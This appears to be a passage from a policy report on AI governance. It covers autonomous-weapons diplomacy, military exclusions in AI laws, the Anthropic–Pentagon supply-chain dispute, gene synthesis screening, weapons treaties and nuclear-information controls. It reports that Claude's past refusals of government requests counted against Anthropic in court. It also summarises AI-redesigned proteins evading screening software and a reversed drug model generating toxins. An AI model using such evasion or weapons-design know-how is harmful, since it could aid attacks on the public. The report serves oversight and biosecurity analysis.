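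In 2021, the United States gave a somewhat different reason for opposing a treaty. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* quotes the US delegation as saying that a non-binding text would help clarify what international law already requires and promote responsible behaviour. According to Stern, Russia has traditionally not wanted to commit itself in advance.

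The American argument is better than Russia's. States may well agree on guidance more quickly than on a treaty, and they can revise it as the technology changes. If existing law needs clarifying, Russia's claim that it is already sufficient is harder to accept. But voluntary guidance is weakest during a war, when an army has the most reason to remove a safeguard that slows its weapons down.

By 2026, treaty supporters had a large majority. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The ICRC describes the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The committee can pass such non-binding resolutions by majority vote.

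The CCW's review conference met in Geneva the following month. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules that could prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, argued that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

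The conference ended on November 21 with a weaker agreement. It gives a group of government experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend its legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* attributes the weaker text to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Activists mostly blamed Russia for obstructing that week's talks.

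The conference decides by consensus, which explains much of this result. The seven countries' proposal had to satisfy the states most opposed to it, so the conference postponed the disputed question of whether the rules would be binding. The same states will be able to block a binding protocol when the experts finish in 2028, and a protocol would apply only to the states that joined it.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Unpredictability also matters for catastrophic risk, but negotiators would have to decide whether a weapon counts as predictable if it works reliably on its own but behaves erratically against another autonomous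 force.

Treaty supporters could negotiate a ban outside the CCW, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. They would not need permission from Russia or the United States. Anews' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021) reports diplomats' standard reply that a ban would be of little use if the countries making the weapons stayed out. The landmine ban did influence some countries that never joined it, but Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it in 2025 because they feared Russia. A ban on autonomous weapons would be harder to verify than a ban on mines, since an army could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous with a software update.

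A treaty without the major powers could still make cheap, large-scale use of autonomous weapons harder if its members refused to export the weapons or their main components. It would do little to stop fast escalation between American, Russian and Chinese forces. Direct agreements between those countries might address that danger better, such as one keeping autonomous boats away from missile submarines. The United States and the Soviet Union made a comparable agreement in 1972 to prevent incidents at sea, without banning any ships.

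## Why do general AI laws leave out the military?

The best-known general AI laws do not apply to armed forces, so they do not back up the rules on nuclear command and autonomous weapons. Lawmakers have given several reasons for excluding the military, some better than others. The exclusions leave many limits on military AI to be set by contracts between governments and AI companies. In 2026 one of those contracts led to a long legal fight between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

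### What the texts exclude

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems that people sell, put into service or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to both modified and unmodified systems, and to private contractors as well as armies. The Act therefore covers software for sorting job applications but not a military drone that selects human targets.

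The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. Article 3(4) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The drafters had little choice, because the organisation's 1949 founding statute contains almost the same sentence. The convention is a little stricter on national security. States need not apply it to activities that protect national security, but only on the understanding that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions.

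The UN has drawn a similar line. In November 2026 the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and development questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance. According to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), a summary of the UN's press release, the draft would affirm the UN's role in discussing non-military uses of AI. The vote was 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions (Russian media counted 42), and the full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies, and Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that it interfered with another UN process. None of the reported objections concerned the exclusion of military uses.

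The UN has a separate process for military AI. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the General Assembly decided in December 2025 to hold informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva. Leaving the military out of a general AI text matters less if another forum covers it, but informal exchanges create no duties.

### Are the reasons good ones?

The EU's AI Act leaves out the military mainly because the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, a rule that recital 24 of the Act cites. This is a convincing reason for the EU not to regulate military AI, but it does not explain why France or Germany should exempt their armies from their national laws. It also does not apply to the US Congress, which has ample power to regulate the American military.

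Secrecy is a more practical concern. General AI laws often require developers to register their systems, document them and report accidents to civilian officials. An army that complied might show an enemy how to fool its weapons. This risk is a reason to require security clearances for inspectors and protect the records, but not to exempt the military altogether. The AI Act already takes this approach with the police, who register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU's database.

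Recital 24 also describes international law as "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. This is partly right, because the laws of war contain targeting rules that no product safety law could replace. However, the weapon reviews they require largely miss the danger of escalation between autonomous forces. The laws of war also barely apply to an intelligence agency that uses AI on its own citizens in peacetime, so they cannot justify the exclusion for national security.

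Governments also fear falling behind their rivals. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* quotes the American delegation's warning that one of the resolutions could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". The United States also voted against the resolution on AI in nuclear command.

This fear is reasonable when a rule takes away something useful and only one side obeys it. A navy that had to pause before returning fire might lose to one that did not. It is a poor objection to reliability rules, because no army benefits from a targeting system that an enemy can trick. It is also a better argument against acting alone than against talking to rivals, and the resolutions the United States opposed were non-binding and addressed to every state.

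### When software moves between civilian and military use

The word "exclusively" in Article 2(3) matters because much military AI starts as a civilian product, and some may later return to civilian use. Suppose mountain rescue teams use a company's software to find people in drone video.

Suppose a company sells software to rescuers, and an army buys it and adapts it to find enemy soldiers. The AI Act doesn't cover the army's use, but the company keeps whatever duties it has for the version it sells to rescuers. If the company markets a single product for both rescue and military use, that product has to comply with the Act, although the Act still doesn't restrict how the army uses it.

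Suppose the army adds live face recognition and lends the system to the police for a weekend to monitor a demonstration. Under recital 24, even temporary use for law enforcement brings a military system within the Act, and the police would have to ensure that it complied. The Act bans the police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. The police could therefore break the law by using software that the army could lawfully use in battle.

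The police might struggle to comply even if they used the system for a permitted purpose, because they could need records of how the developer trained and tested it. The army might have classified those records or never asked for them. Recitals also guide how a law is interpreted without creating duties, so a court might have to decide who was responsible.

Policing is harder to separate from national security. A counterterrorism unit may do both in one investigation, and its government has an incentive to call all of it national security. The EU's top court limited this tactic in 2020. It held in *Privacy International* that EU privacy law applied to telecom companies even when a government ordered them to pass data to its intelligence agencies. The AI Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity", apparently to prevent a similar ruling on AI.

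The military exclusion in Article 2(3) covers AI systems, but the Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models. A developer that sells such a model in the EU therefore keeps those duties even if an army is one of its customers. The Act's protection of national powers suggests that a model built solely for one defence ministry would be exempt, but this is less clear.

### How civilian law still affects armed forces

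Cheverton (2025) argues in *Second-Order Impacts of Civil Artificial Intelligence Regulation on Defense* that the boundaries of these exclusions are "porous" at best. The AI company PrimerAI sponsored the paper, which she wrote for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. She expects civilian law to affect armed forces in three ways.

Armies buy much of their AI from companies that mainly serve civilians, so rules on general-purpose models can change what armies can buy. Restrictions on police surveillance could also shrink the market for tools that intelligence agencies want, making those tools more expensive.

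The law of armed conflict covers military operations, but courts may apply civilian law to a contract or an accident outside those operations. Copyright rulings could also limit the data that developers can use to train models, including models for the military.

Complying with civilian rules can make AI more expensive to develop. Even so, Cheverton wants defence ministries to align their technical standards with civilian ones where possible and to adopt civilian safety tools. This would save money and help in fields like aviation, where military and civilian aircraft may share airspace.

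Cheverton writes for national security officials and treats many of these effects as risks to military capability. Someone worried about catastrophes might welcome the same effects, because an army that uses a civilian model benefits from the tests its developer ran for civilian customers. But those tests are unlikely to check whether the model misreads a radar signal, and the developer can make a separate version for the military.

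Anthropic offers national security agencies dedicated models called Claude Gov. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful use in real time and sometimes intervene, but the monitoring in Claude Gov can only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

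In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to drop the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not been written to address.

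Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's "any lawful use" order of January 9, 2026, then extended the demand to all of the department's contracts for AI services.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. On February 26 Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted.

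At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence. The company received the formal notices, dated March 3, the next day. That morning, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei emailed him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

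### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two procurement statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, District Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit one of the statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The Pentagon could still buy its AI from another company.

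The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reviewed the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On April 8 it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation 2–1.

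The wording of the two laws explains much of the difference. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the second statute covers manipulation by "any person", so the majority did not require a hostile motive. The dissenting judge would have required one, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

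The two courts also viewed similar facts differently. Lin thought that Anthropic's public statements had provoked the government, while the D.C. Circuit majority blamed the company's refusal to accept a contract term. Lin found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government eventually dropped its claim to the contrary. But according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The majority also cited instances in which Claude had refused government requests, though Anthropic had since resolved them.

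On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. This somewhat overstates the ruling's reach, because the majority also relied on Anthropic's restrictions and Claude's past refusals, and many contractors have no equivalent. But every AI developer trains its own models, so the part of the reasoning about training could apply to any of them.

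The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon may keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts under the second statute, but Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures.

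### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government argues that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and that a supplier with its own list of forbidden uses is in effect adding private rules to the public ones. There is also a military argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writing for a think tank that supports the Pentagon, stresses the uncertainty that arises when a vendor of essential AI reserves control over lawful military uses. A Pentagon official testified that Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception, which, if accurate, would be a terrible arrangement during a missile attack.

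One argument for letting the supplier set limits is that it knows its product. Amodei wrote that Anthropic based the limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and did not mean to second-guess military operations. Similarly, an aircraft manufacturer sets a maximum speed without claiming authority over air force operations. Another argument is that a company may decline to sell something, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

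The supplier's argument supports Anthropic's refusal over lethal autonomous warfare better than its refusal over surveillance. On autonomous warfare, the company mainly made a technical claim that it was well placed to judge, although the Pentagon could run its own tests. On surveillance, it mainly objected that the law was out of date, which is more a matter for Congress than for a company. The democratic argument doesn't fully support Hegseth either, because Congress is also part of the elected government and his policy came from a memorandum, not a statute.

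Both sides could have kept their principles if the Pentagon had bought its AI from another company. The courts are still deciding the harder question of whether the government may also penalise a supplier for refusing.

### What contracts can and cannot do

A contract can impose real limits where no statute applies. The parties can write one in weeks, adapt it to a classified project, and require tests or reports that no legislature has considered. Anthropic's terms included its restrictions for about two years, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret clearance during that time.

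But contracts are hard to enforce when the supplier cannot see how the customer uses the product. The district court described Anthropic's restrictions as "purely contractual", because the company had no technical means of enforcing them and no direct view of how the Pentagon used Claude. If an officer had broken the terms on a classified network, Anthropic might never have known. People harmed by a forbidden use would also usually have no rights under the contract.

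A contract also binds only the parties that sign it. If the Pentagon can choose among five capable suppliers, a limit holds only if all five insist on it. Suppose that each has an 80% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that all five insist is then:

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

These numbers are invented, and suppliers do influence each other, but competition weakens a limit that works only if every company agrees to it. A government can also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, without negotiating with its developer.

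The D.C. Circuit's ruling could make such limits rarer by deterring suppliers from asking for them. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government could now exclude other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all the measures against it stood, and a smaller company might not survive a similar loss.

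A statute would avoid most of these problems because it would apply to the Pentagon whichever model it bought. Congress could settle both disputed uses this way, but the Senate committee's draft defence bill permits autonomous weapons under supervision. Its protections against domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills, according to Liang.

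## How do sector rules limit AI help in making weapons of mass destruction?

Most sector rules against weapons of mass destruction control materials, equipment or services, which an attacker needs no matter how good a chatbot's advice is. The main exception is nuclear weapons, where the law also controls information.

In biology, the most important rule of this kind is gene synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each order and customer. Governments can also limit dangerous research by refusing to fund it. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* describes a US policy of July 2026 that bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", such as work that could make a biological agent spread more easily. The ban applies whether or not the researchers use AI.

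Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction as a direct path from a capable model, through a malicious person, to an attack. If so, blocking one step would prevent the attack, provided nobody can get around the block.

### How much does AI help a novice?

Controls on materials make the most sense if laboratory work stays hard even for people with good advice. The best direct evidence on whether it does is a randomised trial from summer 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). Some of the 153 novices could use language models, while the others had only the internet. All of them attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus.

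About four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the main set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. By a rough calculation, the result is consistent with AI lowering the success rate by up to nine percentage points or raising it by up to six, which would nearly double it. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range included no effect.

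The trial therefore makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Those models are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models.

SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and RAND, a research institute, analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. Lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only reason for the weak result. This makes the trial less reassuring, because a better model may well make fewer mistakes, even though it will not give a novice hands-on skill.

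AI helped much more with work at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models answered over 17% of tasks correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The paper's figure of 4.16 times greater accuracy appears to be an odds ratio, since the accuracy itself was about 3.5 times as high. On one set of long virology questions, the AI group did no better than the internet-only group.

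Automation could also reduce the need for hands-on skill. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* describes how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory. The combined system tested over 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a protein by about 40%, though people still had to keep the laboratory running.

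### How gene synthesis screening works

DNA synthesis is a promising chokepoint because it turns a sequence on a screen into physical genetic material. Screening usually has five steps:

1. **Order.** A customer sends the supplier a DNA or RNA sequence as text.
2. **Customer check.** The supplier verifies who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material.
3. **Sequence check.** Software compares the order with "sequences of concern", which are stretches of genetic code linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
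4. **Review.** If the software finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use. They then fill, delay or refuse the order, and may report it to the authorities.
5. **Record.** The supplier keeps a record so that investigators can later trace who bought what.

A match can come from a legitimate customer, such as a vaccine laboratory that needs part of a dangerous virus, so the customer check and the review are as important as the software.

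The nucleic acid synthesis industry began screening voluntarily. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists built poliovirus by chemical synthesis and private groups started looking for ways to prevent misuse. The US health department issued screening guidance in 2010, which *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* calls the first from any national government.

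The case for requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders is stronger than the case for leaving screening voluntary. Gammack, who works at a DNA supplier, argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays orders, so a company that skips it may win the business. One careless supplier can also undo the work of all the others, because a dangerous customer needs only one seller. *Double-Edged DNA*, an older article in Issues in Science and Technology, made a reasonable case against regulation, arguing that rules take a long time to write and are hard to change when technology moves quickly.

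### The law in the United States

In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that required researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the two stages of screening. From April 2025, suppliers would check sequences of 200 or more nucleotides, the units of genetic code. From October 2026, they would check sequences of 50 or more and look for harmful functions as well as listed pathogens.

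On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days. The White House missed the deadline by 15 months, leaving suppliers unsure what to prepare for. On 2 October 2026, Ram (2026) warned in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the second stage would begin on 13 October without the promised guidance. The delay gives some support to the complaint that regulation is slow.

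The replacement finally came on 5 November and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains the main duties. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

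- check every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The 2024 framework let suppliers choose their own software and certify their own compliance. NIST will now test both the software and the suppliers. It can also update the list of dangerous sequences without a new policy, which partly answers the objection that rules go out of date. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university.

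The policy applies only to people who take federal money, and about a quarter of American research on human pathogens uses none. A future president could also revise the policy, and NIST's duties depend on funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who welcomed the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time.

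Congress could extend the screening duty to every supplier. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Commerce Department to require screening by gene synthesis providers. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, co-sponsors it. A House bill on the same subject has been in committee since August, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills expire when this Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and pass the combined bill early in the next Congress.

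In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biologists and former officials in an open letter calling for mandatory DNA synthesis screening, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. AI companies have some self-interest in this, since DNA suppliers would bear the cost. But Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, report that the suppliers broadly support legal requirements too. They also warn that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so badly designed rules could protect incumbents.

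### Europe and other countries

Screening is not yet mandatory across the European Union or in the United Kingdom. The table shows the main instruments as of late 2026.

| Place | Instrument | Status | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | National policy of November 2026 | In force, in stages | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| United States | S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Bills | Suppliers, including those with no federally funded customers under S. 3741 |
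| European Union | Biotech Act | Proposal of December 2025 | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU |
| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary | Suppliers and users |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled | Private suppliers as well as public bodies |

The EU proposal would be the strictest of these. National authorities would audit suppliers according to risk, and fines could reach 5% of a company's annual worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Because each member state would enforce the rules, a supplier might face different checks in different countries. *Closing the implementation gap* proposes a common European framework for screening sequences and verifying customers.

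### Can AI-designed sequences get past the software?

Software that looks for resemblance to known threats can miss a dangerous protein if AI can change the protein's sequence while keeping its function. In a test published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers used AI to redesign proteins of concern and ran the sequences through the screening programs that suppliers use.

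The programs could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences at first. After the researchers and software makers updated the programs, they detected on average about 97% of the designs judged most likely to keep their function. The companies released the updates before the paper appeared.

The test took place entirely on computers, and the researchers did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. The 97% figure also describes only one kind of redesign at one time. A later design tool could lower it again, so a rule that certified a supplier's software only once would lose its value. NIST's continuing tests are therefore one of the better features of the American policy, if they are funded.

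### Where the chokepoint fails

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out targets for 2030 on behalf of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work. They want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% screen and that nine in ten of those succeed. The chance of catching a dangerous order sent to a randomly chosen supplier would be:

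0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

A buyer who knew which suppliers did not screen would face no such risk. Monrad and colleagues therefore also want enough secrecy that a malicious buyer can't tell which companies might let an order through. This is hard to reconcile with the American policy, because researchers need to know which suppliers are certified, and anyone who sees that list can work out which companies are missing, though some of those may still screen. A law covering every supplier would remove the problem.

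Each supplier sees only its own orders. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worries that someone could split a project across several companies so that no single order looks suspicious. Reports to a central authority would help only if at least some of the orders were flagged.

Some laboratories own benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA on the spot, so no supplier sees the sequence. The new American policy requires these machines to run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. It applies only to new machines, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older ones remain in laboratories. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the older machines.

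About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, which has no national screening policy. Some of the largest, including BGI, belong to an international consortium whose members promise to screen. American rules also reach some foreign suppliers, who have to comply if they want federally funded customers. American buyers make 30–40% of purchases worldwide, and Mehta and Hopkins think US rules covering the whole market could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders.

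The rest would be hard to stop at the border. Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* notes that American agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it. ChinaTalk suggests adding screening to the US–China talks on AI. This seems sensible, since neither government benefits from the sale of a pathogen to a terrorist.

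Gronvall adds that people can also obtain or alter a pathogen without synthesis. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

### Design tools and chatbots

A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict how those sequences behave or propose new ones. In a sign of how advanced these tools have become, researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute reported in August 2026 that AI had designed the complete genomes of 16 working viruses. The viruses infect only bacteria and could lead to new treatments.

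Chatbots and design tools create different dangers. A chatbot can explain things to a beginner, so the main worry is that more people could attempt an attack. A design tool is of little use to someone who can't judge its output, but it might let an expert make something more harmful than anything found in nature.

Chatbots and design tools need different rules. A few large companies run the leading chatbots on their own servers, where they can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. University laboratories make many design tools and often release them for anyone to download. The developer then can't see or stop what people do with them.

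A model's size is also a poor guide to its danger. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which Trump revoked in 2025, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for general models. Convergence Analysis notes that the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. California's SB 53 has no equivalent and covers only general-purpose models, so it excludes specialised design tools, however dangerous their output.

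Legislators could require developers of design tools to vet their users or to leave data on the most dangerous pathogens out of training. Either requirement might be justified for a few tools, but applying them to every protein model would burden much medical research. Screening is a better general approach, because a design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. For chatbots, screening works best alongside developers' duties to test for CBRN risks. The distinction between chatbots and design tools may not last, since a chatbot that can operate a design tool could give a beginner some of an expert's abilities.

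### The chemical and biological weapons conventions

Two treaties ban whole classes of weapon, whatever tools people use to develop them. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines a chemical weapon largely by purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for industry, medicine, research or another permitted use, and its type and amount fit that use.

This wording covers even new chemical weapons designed with AI. Convergence Analysis describes how researchers reversed a drug-discovery model so that it selected for toxicity. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents and new compounds predicted to be deadlier. The researchers made none of them, but the ban would apply to anyone who made one as a weapon, even if the chemical was on no list.

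The treaty's inspections are less flexible because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons checks declarations and inspects sites mainly on the basis of lists of known weapons and their ingredients. When attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, the treaty already banned that use, but its members did not add the Novichok family to the lists until 2019. A new AI-designed chemical could also be missing from the lists and go unnoticed.

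The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, also bans biological agents according to their purpose, but it has no inspectors. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and officials blamed contaminated meat. Investigators later showed that the victims had been downwind of a military plant. The Soviet Union had joined the convention and was secretly breaking it on a huge scale.

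Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspections would miss violations while exposing commercial and defence secrets. The first objection has some merit, because a biological weapon can be grown from a tiny sample in the same equipment that makes vaccines, whereas a military stock of chemical weapons usually weighs many tonnes. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN that his administration would develop an AI verification system for the convention. Software might detect odd purchases or publications, but it could not replace a visit to a suspicious laboratory.

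The treaties bind governments, which must then forbid the weapons in their own criminal law. Those laws apply to someone who plans to make such a weapon with a chatbot's help. Police can arrest that person if they find out about the plan, which they might do through a DNA supplier's report.

### Nuclear secrets

American law also controls knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design or manufacture is "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is classified as soon as it exists, without any official decision. In principle, the law could cover a weapon design that an AI model derived from published physics.

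Nobody knows how well that would hold up in court. In 1979 the government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb that its author had based on public sources. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the law was constitutional.

Secrecy also makes AI models harder to test. A developer that isn't allowed to know weapon secrets can't check whether its model reveals them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains America's nuclear weapons, is able to check, and it began testing Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. It also helped the company build a classifier, a program that sorts harmless nuclear questions from dangerous ones. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of dangerous queries in a test on artificial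 conversations, with no false alarms.

Real use is harder because dangerous conversations are rare, a base-rate problem that also affects missile warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of 100 million conversations are dangerous and that the classifier wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand. It would catch about 95 of the dangerous ones and flag about 100,000 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in a thousand would be real. A test would need thousands of harmless conversations to detect an error rate that low. Reviewers could still use the flags to decide which conversations to read, but a flag alone would not justify accusing anyone.

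The arrangement is voluntary and can't protect a model that people download and run themselves. Even so, someone with a complete weapon design would still need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make and which governments guard closely. Leaked nuclear knowledge is therefore more useful to a state with its own enrichment plant than to a terrorist.

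## Can sector regulators protect critical infrastructure from AI?

AI could cause a disaster in a power station, grid or water system in two ways. The operator might install AI that makes a mistake, or an outsider might use AI to break in. Chin similarly distinguishes models that fail at something people want from models that succeed at something people don't want.

Suppose a water company uses software to set how much chlorine it adds. If the software adds too much, the company's regulator can order tests or ban the software. If a criminal abroad uses an AI model to take over the chlorine pumps, the regulator has no power over the criminal or the model's developer. It can only require the company to make its pumps hard to take over and to be ready to recover quickly from an attack.

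### AI inside a nuclear power station

Civil nuclear power shows how much a strong regulator can do about the first danger. A British nuclear operator must have a safety case, a written argument backed by evidence that its plant is safe enough. The regulator can block a significant change if the argument is weak. American operators submit a similar safety analysis.

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the nuclear regulators of Canada, the UK and the US, discusses how AI might fit into this process. It is a statement of principles and binds nobody. One of its examples is an AI system that advises staff in a reactor's control room. The operator's argument would develop roughly as follows:

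1. The operator describes what the AI does, which tasks remain with people, and what could happen if the AI gave bad advice.
2. It finds the existing standards that apply, such as those for control rooms and safety software, and looks for gaps. No standard covers this use of AI specifically.
3. It fills the gaps with other protections, preferably conventional equipment that engineers already understand.
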